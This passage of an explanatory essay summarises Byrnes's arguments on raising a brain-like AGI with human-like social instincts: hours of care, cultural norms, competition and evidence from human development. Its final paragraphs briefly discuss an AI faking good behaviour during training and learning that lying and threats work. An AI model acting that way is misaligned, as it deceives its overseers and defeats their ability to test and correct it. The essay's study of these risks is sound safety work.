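Stable foster placements in Bucharest were associated with better outcomes, which suggests that a short period of good care may not be enough. Lessons that nobody reinforces can fade, and harm can build up with longer exposure to a bad environment.

An AGI that could live through 20 years in a week would gain experience quickly. Developers could also raise one AGI and copy the result, so even 5,000 hours of human company would be needed only once. But every copy would also have any fault caused by a mistake in the upbringing. Developers might not notice the fault, because they would have no unaffected copies for comparison, while families usually notice when one child turns out badly and the others do not.

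Nobody knows how many hours an AGI would need, and the figure of 5,000 is only an example. The animal studies suggest the minimum may be far below what a normal childhood provides, since isolated monkeys began to recover with six hours of company a week.

### Cultural content

Children's ideas of fairness come to reflect the norms of their own society, so an AGI with a drive to follow norms would need examples of good ones. It might adopt bad norms just as readily.

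Recordings and text are well suited to this task because they contain an enormous range of human conduct, an AGI could study them quickly, and designers could remove or label whatever they disliked. But the designers would have to decide whose norms to teach, since parents in different societies would disagree about which characters deserve admiration. Any consistent error by the people writing the labels would become part of the AGI's character.

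Researchers disagree about how far exposure to culture can instill human values. Some think these values are mostly concepts that people learn through language, by prediction, as language models do. If so, the right library might give an AGI most of what it needs to acquire them. Byrnes thinks that language models absorb culture this way but people don't. In his view, innate drives make people want to adopt the norms of those around them, particularly those they like or admire. An AGI without those drives could know every norm in the library and care about none of them, like the high-functioning sociopaths he describes. On this account, an AGI would need relationships with people before cultural content could have much effect on it.

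### A tolerable world afterwards

Attacks by normal monkeys probably made things worse for the monkeys Harlow had raised in isolation, and later training could override the early values of language models. An AGI could also correctly learn that lying and threats work well in the world, whatever its childhood had taught it.

Engineers have the least control over this condition. They could release the AGI gradually, choose its first tasks and limit whom it worked with. They could also avoid rewarding it with praise from users who prefer flattery to the truth. But these measures would only extend its childhood, and Byrnes argues that someone eventually needs an AGI that stays good without them.

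Competition could also undo the benefits of a good upbringing, even if every AGI kept the character it grew up with. Byrnes expects competition to favour selfish and ruthless AGIs over generous ones, as companies and governments replace the systems that lose. Fewer and fewer AGIs would then be the kind their designers hoped for. An honest child raised in a corrupt city faces similar pressure, but an AGI could also have to compete with thousands of copies of its most successful rival.

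### Arguments from human examples and from mechanism

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of argument that an AGI with social instincts would be safe. One relies on human examples. If the AGI were inside the normal human range in every respect, everything we know about how people turn out would apply to it, and nobody would need to understand why. The other relies on an explanation of how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, which would let us predict how a new combination would turn out. Byrnes says this explanation would take a whole textbook, which nobody has written.

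The argument from examples is easier to make, but an AGI would almost certainly be outside the human range. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists may understand only part of the circuitry behind our social instincts, perhaps the 20% that accounts for 80% of the behaviour. An AGI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain can hold, and nobody knows how that would affect its motives. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and good character in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and kind, but Byrnes thinks very badly of William Shockley, who was also brilliant and shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor.

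Some of the differences would be deliberate. Byrnes would like to leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. But he suspects that removing a major emotion could impair the AGI's ability to echo other people's feelings, which its sympathy would depend on. Artificial caregivers, labelled videos and merged copies would also take the AGI further from the human range. Each change might be an improvement, but the fact that human families usually raise decent people would then be weaker evidence about how the AGI would turn out.

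Researchers understand the mechanism of imprinting well enough to make a reasonable prediction about a chick that spent its first day beside an object no chick had seen before. They know what attracts a chick, which part of its brain stores the memory, and which drugs extend or shorten the period in which it can imprint. They have no comparable account of human attachment, so a designer who replaced half of family life with something else could not predict the outcome.

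Designers could fill some of the gap by examining the AGI's internal activity or observing it in a confined setting, but Byrnes doubts that these checks would be enough without a theory.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets a lower standard, under which an AI's motives need not resemble a human's. They need only produce safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually meets that gives it a chance to go rogue. Designers who accepted this would not need to reproduce a childhood, provided they could train and test for those situations. The essay acknowledges that its argument does not deal with an AI that fakes good behaviour during training, or with one that finds a harmful plan its principles happen to allow. A brain-like AGI poses a further difficulty because it learns continually, so its motives might change between passing the tests and meeting a dangerous situation.
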